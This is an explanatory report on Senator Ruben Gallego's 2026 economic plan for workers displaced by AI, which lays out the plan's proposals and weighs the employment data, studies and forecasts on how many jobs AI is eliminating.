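# Senator Ruben Gallego's 2026 economic plan and its answer to AI job loss

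## What does the plan propose, and how did it come about?

"Saving the Middle Class and Restoring the American Dream" is a 32-page economic plan that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, released on October 7, 2026. Gallego proposes a public jobs program for people who lose their work to artificial intelligence (AI), in the style of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's relief and public works programs of the 1930s. He also wants to triple the unionized share of the American workforce by 2035, tax automation and data centers, and raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $20 an hour. The plan is a policy statement with no legal force, so Congress would have to pass legislation to enact any part of it.

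### Gallego and his reasons for the plan

Senator Ruben Gallego, the son of immigrants, grew up poor with three sisters and a single mother. According to *Meet Ruben*, the biography on his Senate website, he worked in a pizza restaurant, on construction sites and in a meat-packing plant, then earned a degree from Harvard and served in Iraq as a Marine infantryman in 2005. He entered the Arizona House of Representatives in 2011 and the US House in 2015. In 2024 he won his Senate seat against the Republican Kari Lake, with 50.1 percent of the vote to her 47.7 percent.

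Unions feature prominently in Senator Ruben Gallego's account of his own life. In a June 2026 speech to the Communications Workers of America, he recalled that the relatives who did well in construction were the ones in unions, with guaranteed hours and pay. He also said that workers should share in the wealth from the AI boom.

Gallego gave The Washington Post two reasons for publishing the plan, according to Political Wire's *Ruben Gallego Debuts a New Economic Plan* (2026). He hoped to shape his party's agenda if Democrats retook the Senate in the November midterm elections, and he acknowledged that the plan includes policies he would champion if he ran for president in 2028. *Gallego rolls out ambitious plan to insulate workers against AI* (Everett, 2026) reports that he declined to tell the news site Semafor how he would handle 2028.

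The plan is one of several from Senator Ruben Gallego, who had published an energy plan in 2025 and a housing plan in January 2026. An education plan followed in September, and *‘We can’t just be anti-Trumpers’* (Sievers, 2026) reported that he pitched that one too as preparation for a Democratic majority. NOTUS's *Ruben Gallego, Flirting With 2028 Bid, Backs Key Demands of Labor Unions* mentions tax plans that two other Democrats, Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker, released in March, and places Gallego somewhere in the middle of the party. More centrist Democrats had avoided backing a $20 minimum wage, while Gallego had not endorsed the wealth tax on billionaires that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Sanders had also just called for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Gallego told NOTUS that he was not ready to endorse Sanders's stock tax but "would not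 be against it", and that some AI profit arguably came "off the public good".

The proposals combine exact figures with rather open-ended aims, perhaps because the plan is meant to serve both a Senate majority and a candidate. A majority needs measures it can draft and pass, while a candidate mostly needs to show voters a direction.

### AI displacement, collective bargaining and union density

AI displacement is the loss of a job because an employer uses AI or other automation to do the work. If an insurer buys software that processes claims and then dismisses 30 of its 100 claims handlers, AI has displaced 30 workers. If the insurer keeps all 100 but stops hiring, AI has displaced nobody, although some young applicants will not find a job there. If it dismisses 30 people because it has lost customers, but tells the press that AI was the reason, AI has not displaced those 30. The distinction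 matters because Gallego's jobs program is for AI-displaced workers, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a paper from the research group Equitable Growth, treats the pace and size of job displacement from AI as uncertain, but argues that this uncertainty does not justify delaying help to workers.

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates with an employer on behalf of the employees as a group. If they reach an agreement, they sign a contract on pay, hours and working conditions. The contract can also cover technology. For example, a union might ask for notice before the employer introduces new software, or for retraining when the software takes over someone's tasks. American unions generally negotiate with one company or franchise at a time. Under sectoral bargaining, unions agree on terms for a whole industry,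 as NOTUS reports they do in Germany and Sweden.

Union density is the share of employees who belong to a union. In Arizona it was 4.1 percent in 2025, among the ten lowest in the country, according to federal figures in Boan's *Gallego's $20 Federal Minimum Wage Plan Draws Criticism* (2026). Density matters to a plan about AI because workers without a union have little say over whether and how an employer automates. *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that collective bargaining helps workers protect existing jobs and find new ones when technology changes. It also notes that high density alone has sometimes not been enough, which bears directly on Gallego's target.

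### From the June memo to the October plan

The plan began in June 2026, when Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published a short memorandum outlining five "pillars", or groups of proposals. He asked the public to send in ideas and personal stories through an online form by August 7.

Gallego argues in the memo that Americans could once raise a family on a blue-collar wage, but that in the 1990s and 2000s, policies created by elites and corporations encouraged companies to move such work abroad. He says workers were told to go to college and move to a "superstar" city, advice that no longer looks safe now that automation and offshoring threaten white-collar and service jobs too. He blames the federal government for stagnant wages and growing corporate concentration, and complains that technology too often replaces workers when it could make them more productive.

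Gallego treats AI as one cause among several, along with trade, weak unions and corporate concentration, which is why so much of the plan concerns wages and bargaining power in general. The memo has no estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated or will eliminate, and Gallego concedes in it that the effects of new technology "are not yet certain". Someone who accepts his diagnosis could support most of the remedies even if AI turned out to displace few people, and evidence of heavy displacement would not by itself justify a $20 minimum wage or a ban on mergers.

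Between the memo and the full plan, Gallego began to speak about AI in much darker terms. *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026), a post on the liberal political blog Blog for Arizona, reports a September message in which he compared AI's developers to Dr. Frankenstein and said that Congress needed to act. He cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could become smart enough to kill people. He also cited comments attributed to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, that people in the industry sincerely believe the risk of AI causing human extinction in the next ten years is above 10 percent. Gallego proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in response. The October plan addresses employment, and its measures would do little about these risks to human survival and control over AI.

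The full document came out on October 7. Senator Ruben Gallego's *In Arizona, Gallego Touts Plan to Strengthen Middle Class* (2026), a press release of October 14, again refers to five pillars, without listing their names. The longest press account is by Tosin Akintola in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes nearly all of the plan but quotes it at some length. Sorted by subject under the names that the pillars had in June, the proposals compare like this:

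| Pillar (June name) | June memo | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Wages and Improve Benefits | $20 minimum wage; double private-sector union density by 2035; explore sectoral bargaining; a tax code that favors work over automation | $20 minimum wage in steps from 2027 to 2030; triple union density by 2035; sick, vacation and family leave; higher pay for overtime and holiday work |
| Create and Protect Quality Blue Collar Jobs | Investment in industries such as chipmaking and tourism; protection from "full automation" and offshoring; stronger antitrust law | Corporate "robot" tax; 10% tax on data centers' gross receipts; a duty to bargain over workplace technology; limits on automation; a ban on the largest mergers |
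| Restore Worker Trust in Government | A stronger unemployment system; New Deal-style jobs programs; rules on surveillance of workers | Expanded unemployment insurance; a public service jobs program for AI-displaced workers; an "Office of Worker Advocacy" and a "Worker Empowerment Corps" |
| Expand Job-Creating Entrepreneurship, Focusing Outside of Superstar Cities | Federal help for local development; less red tape for small businesses; better transport links for smaller cities | Little detail in press coverage |
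| Help Workers Find Jobs Faster | Rules against fake job advertisements; more apprenticeships | Little detail in press coverage, apart from career pathways into union work |

The union target changed more than it first appears. In June Gallego wanted to double density in the private sector. In the October text, as Reason quotes it, the goal is to "triple union density by 2035", with no mention of the private sector. So the multiplier rose, and the base seems to have changed with it. In round numbers, 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to unions, against 10 percent of all employees, because government workers join at far higher rates. Doubling the private figure gives 12 percent of private-sector employees. Tripling the overall figure gives 30 percent of everyone. (Boan writes of tripling union *membership*, which would be an easier goal in a growing workforce, since membership can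 rise while density stands still.)

The jobs proposal became narrower, or at least more specific, between June and October. In June Gallego wrote of several jobs programs, which could support service nonprofits, care for children or build infrastructure, and he did not say who would qualify. The October text proposes a single program whose jobs would let "AI-displaced workers" help families and serve communities. In the memo, Gallego also wanted taxes to reward work over automation. The October plan proposes a robot tax, which would make it more expensive to replace workers with machines or software, and a separate levy on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs.

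Gallego's proposals on automation itself also became stricter. In June he proposed protection from "full automation", and by October he was proposing "hard caps on technology deployment" and requirements for "human operators". He is more careful about an outright ban. Akintola reports only that he would consider banning "complete automation".

Sectoral bargaining may have become less prominent in the plan. NOTUS called it the most distinctive policy in the June announcement, though Gallego said even then that it was "not going to make sense for every sector". It is absent from the list of union measures that Reason quotes from the October text. That list consists of automatic certification once more than half of the workers have signed union cards, a ban on compulsory anti-union meetings, bargaining rights for all workers, and career pathways into union work. The omission is weak evidence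 that Gallego dropped the idea, since a summary list can leave out a policy that he takes up elsewhere. It is also unclear how far the public's comments influenced any of these changes, and Gallego's October 14 release does not mention them.

### Which parts already exist as bills

Bills exist for several of the older labor proposals. Gallego introduced one for a $20 minimum wage in February 2026, four months before the memo. He and colleagues have also introduced the Restoring Overtime Pay Act, which 34 organizations have endorsed, including the union federation AFL-CIO and the United Auto Workers. He also supports the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act, a broad revision of federal labor law that would, among other things, ban captive audience meetings, which workers must attend while their employer argues against a union.

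In a Labor Day statement, Senator Ruben Gallego (2025) pointed to two narrower labor bills. He introduced the Striking and Locked Out Workers Healthcare Protection Act, which would prevent employers from canceling or altering striking workers' health insurance. He also backed the No Tax Breaks for Union Busting Act, which would stop corporations from deducting the cost of anti-union activity as a business expense.

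The proposals most directly related to AI are less developed. Neither Gallego's October 14 release nor Akintola's account links the jobs program, the robot tax, the data center tax or the caps on automation to a bill. A bill would have to define whether a worker counts as displaced by AI if the employer also moved part of the work abroad, whether a hospital's own server room is a data center, and how many human operators a warehouse can have and still count as completely automated. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, also needs legal text, so the cost of the plan's newest parts is the hardest to estimate.

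### Mergers, leave, overtime and job advertisements

Gallego would ban mergers involving companies worth more than $100 billion and use the tax code to discourage other large mergers. He would also extend antitrust law to "serial small merger rollups", in which a buyer acquires many small competitors one after another and no single purchase is big enough to attract attention.

The argument for such rules is that competition between employers raises wages. When two hospital groups in the same city merge, nurses have one fewer employer to turn to, and the merged group can pay them less. In the June memo, Gallego similarly links corporate concentration to depressed wages and predicts that "robust competition will create new jobs". Akintola instead thinks employers would not agree to run at a loss, so they would cut jobs to pay the taxes and close some businesses altogether.

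Akintola's objection is somewhat persuasive against the tax penalties but less so against the ban, because a company barred from merging owes no penalty. It does apply to the ban when a failing company's only willing buyer is very large, since blocking the takeover could force the company to close. A bigger problem is that a company's total value is a poor measure of its power over wages. Read literally, the ban would stop Microsoft from buying a ten-person software firm but allow a merger of two mid-sized hospital groups that employ most of the nurses in a region. The rule on rollups would cover some mergers like the hospital one, but only where the buyer grew through a string of small purchases.

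Gallego wants the government to require sick, vacation and family leave. Federal law now gives many employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid family and medical leave, but it does not generally require private employers to offer paid sick days or paid vacation. A mandate would be a large change for workers in low-wage jobs, who are the least likely to have such benefits. It would also make employing a person more expensive relative to using a machine, which works against the plan's aim of discouraging automation. The robot tax would have the opposite effect, and which effect is larger would depend on rates that have not yet appeared in a bill.

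Gallego also wants higher pay rates for overtime and holiday work. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, employers owe covered employees one and a half times their normal pay for hours beyond 40 in a week. A higher rate would reward people who work long weeks and give employers a reason to spread the same hours over more staff. The Restoring Overtime Pay Act would put only part of this proposal into law, because it addresses which salaried employees qualify for overtime, not the overtime rate.

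The proposal on job advertisements dates from the June memo, where Gallego calls the search for work "a nightmare, especially for young workers". He wants to regulate "ghost jobs", advertisements for positions that employers don't really intend to fill, and to expand apprenticeships that lead directly to a job. Ghost jobs waste applicants' time and make the labor market look healthier than it is. Regulating them would cost little compared with most of the plan, and it could help anyone looking for work, regardless of why they lost their last job. But it would not create any openings, so the insurer's 30 former claims handlers would send fewer pointless applications and still compete for the same number of real vacancies.

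## How many jobs is AI eliminating?

The official figures for late 2026 show few new layoffs and little hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), put the unemployment rate at 4.0 percent in November, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 percent, or 7.8 million, a year earlier. About 1.9 million people had been out of work for less than five weeks, the group in which a wave of layoffs would normally show up first. That was 623,000 fewer than in November 2025.

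Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000. Slightly fewer people had work than a year earlier, but unemployment fell because the labor force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. Most of the fall in participation came by January, when the bureau usually updates its population estimates, so some of it may reflect that update rather than people leaving the labor force. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs in November, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the shortfall to high interest rates and inflation.

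The payroll figure shows only the net change in jobs, so it can hide how that change happened. If the insurer from the earlier example stops replacing claims handlers who retire, its headcount falls without layoffs.

Recent graduates are harder to track, because the monthly report breaks unemployment down by education only for people aged 25 and over. The rate for those with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.4 percent in November. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the individual records behind the official unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

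Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young workers who had no degree. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. This is fairly good evidence against a collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence against a modest decline, because the government's survey reaches only a small number of recent graduates each month.

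National totals also cannot separate AI's effect on employment from that of other factors. Researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect by counting the layoffs employers attribute to it, comparing occupations, and comparing companies that use AI with those that don't.

### Employers' stated reasons for layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Its latest monthly release, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), lists 75,321 announced cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the release on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which was 21 percent of the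 total and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. They have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, when Challenger began to track it separately.

Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 percent over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. More than half of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 percent after an exceptional year, so the overall decline is weak evidence that AI is doing little damage. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than in 2025.

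The kinds of employers citing AI are also changing. In November, insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, more than in any other month on record. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, says consumer goods makers and insurers now tie AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done".

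Challenger's figures are not a reliable count of the jobs AI has eliminated. The November figure for AI was more than 16 times October's, which puts October at about 1,300. A handful of large announcements probably drives the series, since the pace of automation is unlikely to change that much in a month. The announcements are also only plans, and a company with a target for 2030 may miss it or change it.

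Employers also have a reason to blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause, since investors may well prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people or lost customers. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who considers AI a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies and has an interest in playing down job losses, but his suspicion is reasonable. One way to test an employer's explanation is to ask which tasks the software has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast similarly want a company's plan to name the work that AI changes.

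Other errors make the count too low. Small companies rarely announce layoffs, some employers would rather not mention AI, and vacancies that companies quietly cancel aren't counted. Even so, AI-attributed cuts averaged only about 13,000 a month in 2026, while American employers have typically laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people a month in recent years.

A survey of workers suggests a much higher number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned in the summer of 2026 by Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Among all 164 million employed Americans, that would be around 5 million people, more than 20 times Challenger's count. Sampling error alone means the share could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 percent, and many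 workers can only guess why an employer let them go. But even 2 percent would be over 3 million people, so Challenger's total is probably too low, though the survey's figure may be much too high.

In the same survey, about 6 percent of respondents said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. We can therefore infer little about the net change in jobs from a count of people who have lost one to AI, since many of them will have found other work, some of it created by AI.

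### Comparisons of more and less exposed occupations

Economists mostly rely on employment data rather than stated reasons for job cuts. They score each occupation for its "exposure" to AI, based either on how many of its tasks AI could do or on how much people already use AI for them. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, and nursing aides score low. They then check whether employment in high-scoring occupations has fallen behind other occupations since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The method works well only if nothing else reduced employment in the exposed occupations over the same period.

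*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the most influential study of this kind. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of companies. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent. In less exposed occupations, young and older workers did about equally well.

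Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate whether AI mostly does an occupation's tasks or mostly helps a person do them. Entry-level employment fell in occupations where AI mainly does the work and grew where it mainly assists. Experience also seemed to protect workers less in occupations with few college graduates, where employment diverged between more and less exposed occupations for workers up to age 40.

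The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which extends the data to June 2026, finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment among young workers in exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among less exposed workers of the same age. The same gap was about 15 percent in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

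The 19 percent means that for every 100,000 young people who would now be working in exposed occupations if those occupations had grown as fast as others, 81,000 are. Most of the other 19,000 never had such a job, rather than losing one, because the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people.

About 12 or 13 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If a fifth of them work in highly exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap amounts to roughly 600,000 missing jobs, or less than 0.4 percent of national employment. The true figure may be well below that, since the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The estimate also probably includes some double counting. When a would-be programmer becomes a nursing aide instead, employment falls in a highly exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one, which widens the gap without changing the total number of jobs.

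A loss of that size would be serious for the people affected but almost invisible in national statistics, which helps explain why broader studies find so little. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks changes in the mix of occupations in the American workforce. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes its first measurement, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to about August 2025. The researchers found a broadly stable labor market, without the drop in the share of people in the occupations at greatest risk that they would expect if AI were automating jobs at scale. But the mix of occupations is an imprecise measure. It would barely change for years if an insurer stopped hiring trainees but kept all its experienced claims handlers.

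In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) similarly compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They detected no effect on employment but found that real wages grew more slowly where people use AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs for young workers but little change in base pay. The two employment results are compatible, because averaging over workers of all ages could conceal a drop among the youngest, but the disagreement about pay is harder to explain.

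Research from 2026 on new graduates points more clearly to harm. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors and finds that among the graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Part of the decline came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

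These results may not contradict Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise in graduate unemployment. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't counted as unemployed. The Census result also concerns the majors most exposed to AI, while Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates in every subject, including many whom AI has hardly affected.

### Studies of companies that adopt AI

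The most direct approach is to find out which companies use AI and track what happens to their staff. In the best-known example, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) links the answers to official records of earnings and hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Chatbots saved their users about 3 percent of working time on average. Their effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 1 percent.

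Newer French research gives a similar picture for total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that companies that used AI intensively did not have significantly different employment levels from other companies. Since late 2022, however, young people's permanent hires in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere. Contract terminations had also declined, roughly offsetting the drop in hiring.

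Spending data show that companies can replace some work with AI very cheaply. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most affected by advances in AI cut labor spending by a dollar for every three cents they added in AI spending. At that rate, $3,000 of AI would replace $100,000 of labor. The paper explicitly does not conclude that total employment will fall, because demand for people who install and maintain AI systems could grow faster than companies replace other workers.

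Company studies have two main weaknesses. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already be growing faster or have better managers, which could hide job losses. One company's use of AI may also cause job losses at another. If an insurer uses AI to cut its prices and takes customers from a rival, the rival may lay people off, and a comparison of the two would make AI look good for employment.

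Evidence from Denmark and France also applies only partly to the United States. French workers on permanent contracts, in particular, have much more protection against dismissal than most Americans, so American employers can cut jobs sooner if they decide they need fewer people.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the dispute is about timing. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Higher rates make new projects more expensive to fund, and technology companies in particular had to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so an ordinary correction in the technology industry could look like the effect of AI.

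Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation in the 2025 version of their paper by comparing more and less exposed workers at the same company in the same month. If a bank cuts all its hiring because interest rates rise, the cut affects both groups and doesn't appear as a difference between them. Young workers in the most exposed jobs still had a 16 percent relative decline in employment. In the 2026 revision, the researchers also found that the gap persists when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and when they account for how sensitive jobs are to interest rates.

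These tests weaken the rival explanation but do not eliminate it. Higher interest rates could lead a bank to postpone a new app while keeping its branches open. It would then hire fewer young programmers but just as many tellers, and a comparison within the bank would make this look like an effect of AI. The revised results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers control for each company's overall hiring, according to 冷眸.

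In the 2026 revision, the gap also shrinks when the researchers control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Their case is weaker on this second point than in 2025, when they reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years. They now describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) similarly thinks that the newer research on college majors strengthens the case that AI plays a role, but that the correction in technology hiring remains part of the explanation.

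Remote work is another possible explanation. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home. One possible reason is that employers can often move such jobs abroad, which would fit Gallego's complaint about offshoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their gap after controlling for remote work, so its role remains unsettled.

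AI is probably one cause of the weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to it, though nobody has established how much of the weakness it explains. The strongest evidence is that employment has fallen in occupations where AI does the work and grown in those where it assists workers. Interest rates and overhiring don't obviously explain that difference.

The studies also measure different stages of the same process. When a company needs less labor, the cheapest response is usually to stop hiring, which avoids severance pay and keeps the people who know the business. Payroll data can show this drop in hiring, but Challenger counts only layoffs. Read literally, Gallego's program for "AI-displaced workers" would also exclude young people who were never hired, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

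Finally, companies take time to make use of what AI can do. Nearly half of American adults in one survey used language models at work by mid-2025, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, but reorganizing a department around AI is much harder than using it occasionally. Managers have to redesign the work, connect the AI to company systems and decide who answers for its mistakes. Procter & Gamble's target date of 2030 gives some idea of how long this can take at a large company.

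AI has also become much more capable since many of the studies were done. Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys ended in 2024, the Budget Lab's first measurement ended in the summer of 2025, and Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025. If Andreessen is right that AI only became good enough in December 2025, none of these studies could have found much. Fairlie and Wu similarly say that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces use AI for its effect on graduates to be detectable. The reassuring results are therefore good evidence about the recent past but not about 2030.

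### Forecasts of job loss

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He also predicted that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years, as quoted in America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. With today's labor force, that would mean about 10 million to 27 million more unemployed people than in November 2026, when the rate was 4.0 percent. The one-year mark has passed without unemployment reaching that range, but the forecast runs until 2030.

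For Amodei's forecast to come true, AI would have to be able to do most junior office work, companies would have to adopt it within a few years, and the people they replaced would have to stay out of work for a long time. The last condition gets the least attention. Half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10 percent, if enough young people found other work.

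Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs assumed a slower transition. In August 2025 they estimated that wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, or 10 to 11 million people in today's workforce, but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point while those workers looked for new jobs. If this took ten years, AI would displace about a million people a year, on top of the many millions whom employers lay off anyway, and most could find new jobs before the next group lost theirs. If it took two or three years, far more people would be looking for work at once. The two forecasts thus differ as much on speed as on what AI will eventually be able to do.

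Others expect AI to add jobs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", arguing that AI expands the demand for labor. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, argues that any effect on net employment so far has probably been positive. Their optimism depends on customers buying more services as prices fall, and on the additional work still needing people. This has usually happened with earlier technologies, but it would be less likely with AI systems that can also do the additional work.

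Short-term predictions have so far tended to be too pessimistic. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment rate in years, but Fairlie and Wu's summer data do not support that. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he expected more job displacement by now. Amodei, Altman and Huang all sell AI or the chips it runs on, so none is a neutral forecaster, but they know more than most people about what the next systems will be able to do.

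The America First Policy Institute rejects predictions of mass unemployment but recommends that the Department of Labor improve how it tracks AI's effects on the workforce. Gallego's jobs program would need such data even more, because no federal statistic identifies the workers the program is meant to help.

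## What would workers who lose jobs to AI be offered?

Gallego would offer workers who lose jobs to AI better unemployment benefits, more apprenticeships and a publicly funded job, which is the most ambitious and the vaguest of the three offers.

### The public service jobs program

The program in the October plan "funds jobs" for workers displaced by AI, according to a quotation in Reason. The wording suggests grants to organizations that would do the hiring, but it does not rule out direct federal employment, the method used by the Works Progress Administration, the largest New Deal jobs program. The work Senator Ruben Gallego suggested in June was help for service nonprofits, child care, public works and other community projects. Charities, cities and school districts already do much of this work, which also suggests grants.

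In the memo, the passages that Reason quotes and the October 14 press release, Senator Ruben Gallego does not specify who the employer would be, what the jobs would pay, how long they would last or how workers would prove that AI caused their layoffs. He also does not say whether every eligible worker would get a job or whether the number of jobs would be limited by what Congress funded that year.

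His minimum wage proposal at least implies a floor for pay. If the minimum wage rose to $20 an hour in 2030, a full-time job in the program would pay about $40,000 a year, unless Congress exempted the program. The median customer service representative earned about $43,000 in 2024, the median claims adjuster about $77,000 and the median software developer about $133,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A customer service representative would lose little pay by taking the public job, but a developer would probably hold out for private work until savings ran low.

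The length of the jobs matters nearly as much. A six-month job supports people while they look for other work, and it suits tasks they can learn quickly, such as office work at a food bank. But children do badly with caregivers who leave every few months, and a former claims handler cannot safely operate an excavator after a week's training. The work Gallego has in mind therefore requires either longer jobs or a lot of training, and both raise the cost per person.

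A House bill settles some of these questions. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announces the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies to fund a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax rate would rise with the unemployment rate, so the program could grow when more people needed it. Casar's summary doesn't mention a test of why someone is out of work. The bill aims to offset AI layoffs overall, which is much easier than identifying the people who lost their jobs to AI.

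Gallego could also start with a pilot program. Senator Cory Booker's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* (2026) proposes a model job guarantee in up to 15 communities and regions with high unemployment. Local governments would supply most of the jobs through an online portal, and the jobs would come with health insurance and paid leave. This would show how many people want such jobs before Congress committed to a national program. However, the pilot selects places by their unemployment rate, and most of the job losses from AI may occur in prosperous cities with many office workers.

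### Unemployment insurance and apprenticeships

Unemployment insurance pays people part of their former wages while they look for work. The states run it under federal rules and fund it mainly through payroll taxes on employers. The benefit largely doesn't depend on the reason for a layoff, so a claims handler who loses a job to software gets the same amount as one who loses it in a merger.

Unemployment benefits are often small. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks and aim to replace about half of a worker's wages, up to a weekly maximum. Arizona raised its maximum to $320 in 2022, when a full-time worker on $20 an hour would have earned $800 a week. Many unemployed people get nothing because they quit, worked for themselves, have used up their weeks or never applied. New graduates generally don't qualify because they have no recent earnings.

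In his memo, Gallego promises to strengthen and expand this system but sets no benefit level or duration. The closest thing to a detailed version is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced on October 23, two weeks after Gallego's plan. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) presents the bill as a safeguard against AI displacement. It would set federal minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. Blake lists Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors, but not Gallego.

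The 8.5 percent trigger suits a sudden national crisis better than gradual displacement. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, more than seven million more people would have to be out of work before the national rate reached the trigger. If AI displaced half a million office workers over two years, the trigger would not help them, even if each needed a full year to find a new job. The minimum standards and wider coverage may be the more useful part of the bill, because they would help such workers right away.

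Apprenticeships could reach people not covered by unemployment insurance. A registered apprenticeship is a paid job that combines supervised work with classes and leads to a recognized credential. Time-based programs require at least 2,000 hours on the job, about a year of full-time work, and those in the building trades typically take four or five years. Gallego wants more apprenticeships, along with "pre-apprenticeships", short courses that prepare people to apply. This is one of the few parts of his plan that would directly help a 23-year-old who has never had a job.

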